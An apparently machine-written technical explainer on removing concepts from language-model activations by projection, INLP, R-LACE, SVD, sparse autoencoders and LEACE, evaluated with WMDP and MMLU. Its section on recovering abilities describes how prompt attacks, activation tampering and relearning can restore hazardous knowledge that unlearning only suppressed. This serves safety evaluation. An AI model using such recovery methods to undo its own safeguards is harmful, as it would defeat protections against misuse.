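# Unlearning by projecting out concept subspaces, and whether prompts can recover what was removed

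## What it means to project out a concept

Machine unlearning tries to remove something a model learned in training, such as a person's private data or detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, without changing its other abilities. One family of methods changes the numbers that a language model computes partway through processing a text. Researchers look for a few directions in those numbers that represent the unwanted concept or skill. They then project out the concept by setting the part along those directions to zero, or they only shrink that part. The ability may then be gone, or it may be hidden until someone finds a prompt that brings it back. Much of the research on these methods tries to determine which has happened.

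### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a series of layers. Mistral-7B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer uses the token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. The activation after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, a change to h at layer 10 carries forward into all later layers, but a later layer can also add back what an earlier edit removed.

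Projection makes sense only if concepts lie along directions in activation space. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by writing an activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept the activation encodes. Deleting a concept then means subtracting its vector.

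This picture is only partly right. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has clear counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, but the evidence can depend on how a concept is defined. In one example from the survey, researchers studied a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations, to tell white stones from black, and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished "my stone" from "your stone", because the model represented the board linearly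 in those terms.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear directions is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. This is a concern for removing a whole subject such as virology, because knowledge of it consists of thousands of facts that may not share one direction. That is a reason to remove a subspace, the span of several directions, and then check that it was the right one.

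### The arithmetic

Take k directions, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Then Uᵀh is a list of k numbers, the extent of h along each direction. Multiplying by U turns that list back into a full-sized vector, the part of h that lies inside the subspace. Projection subtracts it:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Attenuation subtracts only a fraction λ of it, with λ between 0 and 1:

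h′ = h − λUUᵀh

An example with three numbers illustrates both. Let h = (2, 1, 5), and let the concept lie along the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The extent of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. The part of h in the subspace is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), so projection leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose extent along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With λ = 0.5, the result is (1.4, 0.2, 5), whose extent along u is 1, half the original. If the subspace also contained the direction (0, 0, 1), projection would leave (0.8, −0.6, 0), reducing the large third number to zero as well.

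Projection and attenuation differ in whether later computation can undo them. The vectors (2, 1, 5) and (3.2, 2.6, 5) differ only along u, and projection turns both into (0.8, −0.6, 5). No later computation on that vector alone can determine which of the two it came from. Attenuation at λ = 0.5 only halves the gap between them, so a later layer or a tester can restore it by doubling. Projection removes information only from that subspace at that layer, and the model may hold the same information along other directions.

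Projecting out u also shortens the vectors of nearby concepts. Suppose a harmless concept has the vector (0, 1, 0). Its extent along u is 0.8, so projection turns it into (−0.48, 0.36, 0), which has length 0.6, a loss of 40%. Only vectors at right angles to u are unchanged, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that feature directions are rarely at exact right angles in practice. More refined transformations include LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept.

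### The model that never saw the data

Part of the demand for unlearning is legal. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, and newspapers have sued developers over the use of their articles, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) recount in *SoK*. Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that would exist if the developer had never used the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) formalize this in *Position*. A developer has trained a model on a dataset D and wants to remove the influence of a subset F. Because training involves chance, it yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the updated model has the same distribution as one trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other.

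Retraining meets this standard by construction, but in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models. The closest example for hazardous knowledge is in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, which a developer could hardly repeat for every unlearning request. They first filtered out biology text that could be used to cause harm, and their strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

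Removing a hazardous skill fits the formal definition of unlearning badly, because a policy, rather than a list of documents, defines what to remove. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and call the rest suppression, editing or obfuscation. Projecting out a concept counts as unlearning only in the looser, common sense of the word.

Unlearning research uses two bodies of text: a forget set, the data whose effect researchers want to remove, and a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. In the strict sense of unlearning, the two together make up the training data. In work on hazardous skills, they are samples. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used biology papers and GitHub documents as forget sets and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Such samples can miss a lot. *SHRED* (2026)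 ran a keyword search of the forget texts and found some trace of the correct answer for 92.9% of the benchmark's biology questions but only 46.1% of its cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A removal that works only on the forget texts would therefore leave much of the subject in place.

### Reading the two scores

WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). The questions cover topics that lead up to or are closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that the benchmark is safe to publish. For each question, the evaluator compares the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer, so blind guessing gets 25%. On the biology questions, chance alone would move a guesser's result by about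 2.4 points either way, so 27% is indistinguishable from guessing. A result far below 25% would be odd, because consistently avoiding the right answers requires some information about which they are.

MMLU measures the knowledge that unlearning should leave intact. It has roughly 14,000 questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects, with the same format and chance level as WMDP. Without this kind of check, a model that had lost its general abilities would look like a success. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a method that raises a model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The method brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to exactly 25% on WMDP's biology questions, but it also damaged the model's basic fluency. The MMLU score fell from 64% to 52%, and the score on MT-Bench,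 a test of conversation, fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10.

Chance accuracy, 25%, is not quite the right target either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model ignorant of biology can beat chance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) accordingly treats 25% as a floor for what a truly retrained model would score. A model that still scores 30% after removal may have no knowledge of biology left. To measure knowledge more directly, O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also reported MMLU's biology subjects separately from the rest, since an average over 57 subjects can hide serious damage to two or three.

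We also cannot tell from a low WMDP score what a direction represented. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained the model Zephyr-7B so that its activations on forget texts moved towards h − c⟨h, v⟩v, the attenuation formula for a single direction v, with c in place of λ. When v was random, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 50.2%. When v was a direction that separates true from false answers, it fell to 32.9%, and MMLU fell from 58.4% to 52.0%. That direction was not chosen for any link with viruses or hacking. Accuracy on a truthfulness test also dropped, so the model probably got worse at hazardous questions because it got worse at giving right answers.

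### Suppression and removal

An ability is suppressed if it no longer shows in ordinary use, and removed if nobody can recover it from the model. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend, and class methods that alter internal representations as suppression. These include RMU, which trains a model to move its activations on forget data towards a random vector. Shankar and colleagues add a level between the two, where the knowledge is weaker inside the model but can still be partly recovered. Their top level, true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They found no method that reaches it among the families they reviewed.

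If a tester recovers an ability, it was still there, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the ability is gone, because another attempt might succeed. Che and colleagues make this point about prompts in particular, noting that nobody can search all possible inputs, so the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

However, the test must not itself supply the ability it is testing for. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had seen very little of the hazardous biology, yet they did well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This shows reading comprehension, and a tester who counted it as recovery would credit a model with recovering knowledge it never had.

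### Ways of getting an ability back

The methods a tester can try depend on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access is full access, including gradients (which show how a small change anywhere in the model would alter its output) and the ability to train the model further. Shankar and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for an attacker who knows the model's architecture or the unlearning procedure the developer used.

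| Test | What the tester does | Access needed | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted recovery | Rewords the question, or adds a prefix or worked examples | Black-box; white-box to search for a prefix with gradients | Text alone is enough to bring the ability back |
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to read the answer off the activations | Grey-box | The information is present, whether or not the model uses it |
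| Editing activations | Adds, removes or rescales a component while the model runs | White-box, as a rule | The rest of the model can still produce the ability |
| Relearning | Trains the model further, often on little data | White-box, or a fine-tuning service | The ability comes back cheaply, though some of it may be new learning |

A tester with only black-box access may have good reason to report that unlearning removed knowledge, even when tampering with the model's activations or weights can recover it. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. One method, representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking), trains a model to turn its activations on forget data away from their original direction. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised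 accuracy to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

Relearning results need a control, because training on biology papers may teach the model biology anew. One control is to train on unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WikiText. The circuit-breaking models quickly regained their hazardous biology knowledge, while the models pretrained on filtered data did not.

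## Finding the directions to remove

The projection formula requires a matrix U whose columns span the concept subspace, and researchers estimate those columns from a model's activations on example texts. Most estimation methods come from earlier work on fairness and grammar, which aimed to remove gender from word vectors or parts of speech from a language model. Much of the evidence on how these methods fail therefore concerns gender and grammar rather than hazardous knowledge, but the geometry is the same.

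### The difference of class means

Suppose a researcher has activations for texts about virology and for texts about other things. The simplest estimate averages each group and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation on the virology texts and μ₋ is the average on the rest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed projecting out the single direction w. The two averages differ only along w, so the projection moves them to the same point. A concept with n classes needs n − 1 such directions.

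*LEACE* (2023) proves that if the two groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. For the usual (convex) measures of error, any spread around that average output can only add to the error, so the predictor can do no better than it would if every text sat exactly at its group's average. If the two averages are equal, it would then give every text the same output, which is a constant guess. *LEACE* also proves the converse: if no linear predictor beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal. For a yes-or-no concept, a projection therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when it removes w.

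That guarantee covers only one layer, the data used to compute the averages, and the label itself. Even if a probe can no longer tell virology texts from other texts, the model may still be able to answer a question about a particular virus, because individual facts vary within the virology group. The averages also reflect every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, so if the forget set consists of biology papers and the retain set of Wikipedia articles, w partly represents academic prose.

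A few outliers can also pull an average away from where most of the group's activations lie. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe using the Tukey median instead, a point chosen so that every plane through it leaves many examples on both sides. It resists outliers but requires too much computation for vectors of several hundred numbers, so they recommend the means in practice.

### Iterative nullspace projection

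Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds its directions by training classifiers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it with the following loop:

1. Collect activations and label each one for the concept.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weights form a vector w₁, and it classifies an activation by the activation's extent along w₁.
3. Project w₁ out of every activation. The extent along w₁ is now zero for all of them, so the classifier is useless.
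4. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. Its weights w₂ are at right angles to w₁, because nothing is left along w₁ to learn from.
5. Project out w₂ as well, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
6. Scale the collected directions to length one and set them side by side as the columns of U.

Because the directions are at right angles to each other, applying the projections one after another is the same as projecting once onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces, where all the classifiers fail. With more than two labels, each classifier has one weight vector per label, so a single round can remove dozens of directions.

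Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older representation with one fixed vector per word. They used 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could at first tell the two genders apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with the learned directions removed, but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked ones removed. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

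The method needs a label for every example and enough examples to represent the texts the model will later process. It also removes many directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 numbers. It took out 738 directions to remove 41 kinds of grammatical relation between words.

### Why R-LACE needs one direction

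Two years later Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that the conclusion about hundreds of directions was wrong. They fixed the number of directions k in advance and looked for the projection that does the most damage to the best possible linear predictor. With P = I − UUᵀ for the projection and θ for the predictor's weights, the problem is

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θᵀPhₙ)

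where yₙ is the label of the n-th example and hₙ its activation. Their algorithm, R-LACE, alternates between improving θ with P held fixed and making P more damaging with θ held fixed. Projection matrices are awkward to optimise, because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set of matrices that may also shrink a direction by a fraction, which is attenuation in the sense used earlier, and it converts the result to a true projection at the end. They advise choosing the smallest k that brings the predictor's error to its maximum.

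They compared both methods on BERT's activations for short biographies. They first compressed each activation to 300 numbers, removed gender, and then retrained a classifier to predict each person's profession. Always guessing the most common label is correct 53.5% of the time for gender and 30.0% for profession.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
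| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

INLP needs so many directions because the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one to remove. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Texts with the concept average (1, 1), and texts without it average (−1, −1). The numbers vary independently around these averages, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. A good classifier relies mostly on the less noisy first number, with weights proportional to (4, 1). Projecting out (4, 1) moves the two averages to about (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), which are still about half as far apart as before. A second classifier can use that gap, so INLP runs another round, which removes everything left in the activation. Projecting out (1, 1) instead moves both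 averages to (0, 0) in one step and leaves the direction (1, −1) unchanged.

The support vector machine that INLP normally uses as its classifier has a further problem. It places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the groups, so only the examples nearest the boundary determine its direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the bulk of each group has no influence on w₁, even though those examples determine the group's average. On GloVe vectors, they achieved with one projection the same removal that took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

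The number of INLP rounds does not measure how many directions a concept occupies. *LEACE* proves that any single projection that blocks every linear classifier of a yes-or-no concept must remove the difference between the two class means. R-LACE's long search must therefore end at roughly the direction found by simply subtracting one class mean from the other.

### The problem of correlated features

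Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue against using a trained probe to find a concept's direction. If the concept tends to occur with another, the probe will use features of both. They prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy.

To see why, suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, where the first represents the concept and the second represents a feature we want to keep. The positive examples are (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1), and the negative examples are the same pairs with the signs reversed. The first number alone separates the groups, with the closest examples at distance 1 from the boundary. But weighting both numbers equally increases that distance to 1.41, so a support vector machine, which maximizes the distance, learns equal weights. When INLP then projects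 out the direction (1, 1), the example (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). This reverses the sign of the feature we wanted to keep and leaves part of the concept in place.

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing in every setting where negation and contradiction were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not reliably help, since in a synthetic task the classifier depended on the concept more after a few rounds than it had at the start. They also proved that repeated projection can eventually shrink the whole representation to zero.

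Some replies change the method. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the shrinking by following the gradients of a nonlinear classifier, which does not flatten one dimension after another. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the directions of the concept and the main task together, so that directions belonging to one are not assigned to the other. In the most strongly correlated setting, its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of labels where the model does worst) was 80.3%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first transform the activations to separate the concept from the task, then apply an existing erasure method. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points,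 while about as much of the concept remained readable.

Replacing the probe with a difference of means only partly solves the problem. In the example above, the positive examples average (2.33, 0.33), so w leans towards the second feature far less than the support vector machine's direction does. It would stop leaning only if the second feature had the same average in both groups, so the most direct remedy is to change the data. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on biographies of people in a single profession, so that profession could not stand in for gender. For hazardous biology, the equivalent is to contrast dangerous texts with harmless biology instead of general prose.

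Researchers can also check afterwards whether a removal took out more than the concept. Elazar and colleagues do this by giving the model the concept's labels as extra inputs and retraining the last layer. If only the concept is missing, performance should recover. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran this check on BERT with grammatical relations. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 87.1% after INLP, which had evidently removed other information too. The check can miss some unrelated losses because the retrained layer can make up for them.

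### Singular value decomposition

The methods so far need labels, and nobody can label every fact in virology. Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs only a pile of activations from texts on the subject. It finds the direction v₁ along which the activations have the largest average squared extent, then the direction v₂ at right angles to v₁ with the next largest, and so on. Write σ₁, σ₂, … for those averages, in descending order. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, keeps the smallest number of directions r for which

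(σ₁ + … + σᵣ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ τ

where d is the length of an activation and τ is a threshold, normally 95%. If the averages were 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4, a threshold of 80% would keep two directions and one of 95% would keep four.

This rule is simple, but a component's share of the variance measures its size, not what it represents. The relevant knowledge could be in the last 5% of the variance, and the first few directions could represent something common to all text. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and found that the leading SVD directions sometimes tracked surface features of the prompt instead of the computation it required.

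The threshold's effect also depends on what the subspace is for. Ronchetti mainly uses the subspace for protection, deriving it from harmless questions and keeping weight changes out of it. An unnecessary direction then only slightly limits the possible edits. But when the subspace itself is removed, every unnecessary direction in it adds to the damage.

The same applies to the decision not to subtract the average activation first. Ronchetti keeps the average because a layer's weights multiply the whole activation, so protecting the layer's output means protecting the average too. But when the goal is to remove a concept, v₁ may be little more than the average that all texts share, and projecting it out would disturb everything the model does.

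One way to find a concept's directions is to apply SVD to the differences between matched examples. An early method for removing gender did this with ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man". When Ravfogel and colleagues tested it in 2022, removing up to ten of the resulting directions did not significantly affect how well a classifier could predict gender. Plausible pairs therefore don't guarantee the right subspace, although a test with only ten pairs is weak evidence about larger sets.

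### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are the decoder vectors, b is a constant, and the numbers f, most of which are zero for any given token, measure how strongly each feature is active. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as terms for cyber threats, so a researcher can look for the ones that belong to the forget set and take the span of their decoder vectors.

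Early selection rules counted how often a feature was active. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) discards features active on more than about 1% of the retain set and ranks the rest by how often they are active on the forget set. *CRISP* (2025) starts with the features whose counts differ most between the two sets, then filters them by the ratio of their total activations.

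*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) uses squared activations instead. A feature's forget score is its average squared activation on the forget set, and its retain score is the same average on the retain set. The method keeps features whose ratio of forget score to retain score is in the top 5% for biology or the top 10% for cybersecurity, then selects those with the highest forget scores. The second step is necessary because a feature that is active on a single forget token and never on the retain set has a very large ratio.

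They justify the ratio with a theorem. Suppose that switching off feature j changes the model's output in proportion to the feature's activation, at the same rate in every context. Then, under some assumptions about noise, the expected change in the output is cⱼ times the average squared activation, where cⱼ measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. cⱼ cancels in the ratio of the two scores, so the ratio compares the feature's influence on forget texts with its influence on retain texts. The argument doesn't extend to the second step, which ranks different features, because each has its own cⱼ. The constant rate is also an approximation at best, because the later layers are nonlinear.

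Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, build a subspace from the decoder vectors of these features. The vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so they apply a QR decomposition, which replaces them with perpendicular vectors of length one that have the same span. Their method, SSPU, uses the subspace to guide further training instead of projecting it out. Projecting it out could remove up to 44% of the dimensions of the activation space, because they use 1,024 features and the activations of their model, Gemma-2-2B, have 2,304 dimensions.

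An SAE never reproduces the activation exactly, and no selection rule can find what it misses. Its dictionary also depends on how it was trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs on a range of tests and found that unlearning was the most sensitive to the amount of training data, the architecture and the degree of sparsity. The retain set matters as much as it does for probes. With Wikipedia text as the retain set, a feature for ordinary cell biology can look like a feature for bioweapons. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) instead uses harmless biology texts and discards nearly every feature that is active on them, with a cut-off of 0.01%.

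### Which layer and which tokens

Each of these methods takes activations from a particular layer, which researchers have often picked without much evidence. Wang and colleagues tried six of Gemma's 26 layers, adjusting the top 10, 50 or 100 features in each. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3 and progressively less at deeper layers. But they compared the layers only by the fall on hazardous questions, and some of the fall at layer 3 could be general damage, because a change there passes through 23 more layers.

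Ronchetti edits deeper layers, the final quarter of the model, reasoning that early and middle layers represent harmless and hazardous questions in much the same way because the vocabulary is the same, and that the representations diverge later. The two choices of layer are hard to compare because the other group wanted the largest effect on the forget set, while Ronchetti wanted the least overlap with the retain set.

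The choice of token positions affects both what the directions represent and how many there can be. The activation at a question's last token can represent the whole question because it can depend on every earlier token. But with one activation per question, 200 questions yield at most 200 directions. Ronchetti uses every token, which gives far more data but also fills the leading directions with common words and syntax. Like the average activation, these directions are useful in a subspace meant to be protected but harmful in one meant to be removed.

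### Removing random directions as a control

Accuracy on the forget set may fall after a removal because the concept is gone or simply because so many directions are. Elazar and colleagues introduced the standard control, which is to remove an equal number of random directions and compare. Removing k random directions from a vector of d numbers takes away, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length, so removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions at random should do nearly as much damage as removing the concept. When INLP removed that many directions to erase grammatical relations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 12.3%.

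Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the comparison using several removal methods. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing INLP's, so those experiments could not show that the model had used the concept. Removing the directions found by mean projection did much more harm than removing random ones. Removing 45 directions for fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%.

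When only a few directions are removed, the random control has the opposite fault and is too easy to beat. One random direction among Mistral's 4,096 dimensions carries about 0.02% of an activation's squared length, so removing it should change almost nothing. A direction estimated from data usually carries much more, whatever it represents. A lack of effect is not conclusive either. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) took models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and used INLP to remove the label the models were supposed to output. A linear probe could then barely find the label, yet one model's accuracy on the task fell by only 1.6 points. They suggest also running the reverse test, which keeps only the identified directions and measures how well the model performs.

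A single random direction is a risky control because it can itself shift the behaviour being studied. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) added one to a model's activations at two strengths, and the behaviour shifted by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Averaging over many random directions reduces the influence of any one of them, and scaling them to change the activation as much as the real removal does makes the sizes comparable. The strictest control is a direction estimated in the same way for an unrelated concept. The truth direction that Dang and colleagues tested, for example, would have passed a comparison with random directions alone.

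## Choosing the erasing transformation

Many transformations can remove the direction that separates two groups of activations. One option is to project it out. Another is to replace every activation with the same vector, but this removes everything else along with the concept. A good transformation makes the concept unreadable and changes the rest of the activation as little as possible.

### Linear guardedness as zero covariance

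Write z for the concept label, with 1 for a virology text and 0 for any other text. The covariance of one coordinate of h with z is positive if the coordinate tends to be higher on virology texts, negative if it tends to be lower, and zero if the two have no linear relation. The central theorem of *LEACE* is that activations linearly guard a label exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with it. For a yes-or-no label this is the condition of equal class averages in another form, because

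Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where p is the share of virology texts. For a label with several classes, z becomes a list with one entry per class, and every coordinate must have zero covariance with every entry.

One half of the proof is the argument already made for class averages: if they are equal, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess. For the other half, suppose the covariance c = Cov(h, z) is not zero. The best constant guess for z is p, with a mean squared error of p(1 − p). Now add a small multiple t of the linear score cᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average of all activations. The error becomes

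p(1 − p) − 2t‖c‖² + t²cᵀΣc

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For small enough t, the second term outweighs the third, so this linear predictor beats the constant guess. The same argument works for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise, because its slope at the best constant guess is also −c.

The theorem covers convex measures of error, so it does not cover accuracy. Suppose a linear score is −1, −1, −1 and 3 on four virology texts and 0 on four others. Both groups average 0, so a probe fitted to that score in the usual way gives every text the same output. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It also notes that a probe is bound to fail on the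 data used to fit the eraser, so an auditor has to test on new texts.

### The LEACE formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, considers all affine transformations, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. Among those that bring the covariance with the label to zero, it selects the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

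The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the average activation μ.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W = Σ^(−1/2). Whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Apply P, the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(h, z). For a yes-or-no concept this is a single direction, the whitened version of w = μ₊ − μ₋. P keeps only the concept's part of the whitened activation.
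4. Multiply by W⁻¹ to turn that part back into the original coordinates.
5. Subtract it from h.

If the activations do not vary at all in some directions, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

LEACE's edit depends on h − μ, so it leaves the average activation unchanged. If activations average 10 along w, LEACE keeps that average at 10, whereas plain projection moves them all to 0, which may be far from anything the later layers received in training. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024), plain projection made one model produce nonsense, while a version that restored a reference average kept its text coherent.

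### A two-number example

Let each activation be a pair (x₁, x₂), and let these four be equally common:

| Activation | Concept | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | present | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −1) | present | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | absent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | absent | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The activations (x₁, x₂) have mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. They average (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, so the class means differ only in the first coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, giving (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with x₂, giving (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1. After either transformation, both groups average (0, 0).

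In this example, LEACE's whitening matrix is W = [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5. It maps the activation (2, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45) and the direction (1, 0) to about (0.89, −0.45), which has length one. The dot product of the two whitened vectors is 1, so the concept's part of the whitened activation is (0.89, −0.45). Unwhitening that part gives (1, 0), and subtracting (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (1, 1).

LEACE makes the smaller change because it uses the correlation between the two numbers. x₂ is uncorrelated with the concept but helps predict x₁, which averages 1 when x₂ is 1 and −1 when x₂ is −1. Setting x₁ to x₂ therefore restores as much of x₁ as a linear map can without bringing the concept back. In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from those linear combinations of coordinates that are uncorrelated with the concept.

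Each coordinate has its own least-squares problem, so the solution stays the same however we weight the coordinates. This is why *LEACE* can prove that the edit is the smallest under a family of distance measures, including the usual one. Orthogonal projection lacks this property because it depends on which directions are at right angles. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) notes that an invertible change of coordinates can change those angles while preserving all the information and every linear score.

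The method also explains what goes wrong with INLP, which finds directions by training one classifier after another. Take the earlier case where the groups average (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with noise of variance 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. The best classifier has weights proportional to (4, 1). INLP measures the concept with those weights and also removes the direction (4, 1), which leaves a gap between the averages. LEACE uses the same weights to measure the concept, but subtracts it along the difference of means:

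r(h) = h − (4x₁ + x₂)/5 · (1, 1)

This closes the gap at a mean squared change of 3.6, compared with 4.5 for orthogonal projection along (1, 1).

LEACE and orthogonal projection delete the same direction, so they retain the same information. In the four-activation example, both leave only x₂, and a newly trained linear classifier could do equally well with either. LEACE's smaller change helps when whatever uses the activations is not retrained, as with the later layers of a language model with fixed weights. LEACE can lengthen individual activations, which orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), although the total variance still falls from 3 to 2.

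### Steering vectors as a special case

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, most often the difference between two class means. To erase a concept, practitioners instead subtract each activation's component along that vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that this subtraction is identical to LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. In that case μ is zero and W is the identity, so the LEACE formula reduces to h − ssᵀh, where s is the steering vector scaled to length one.

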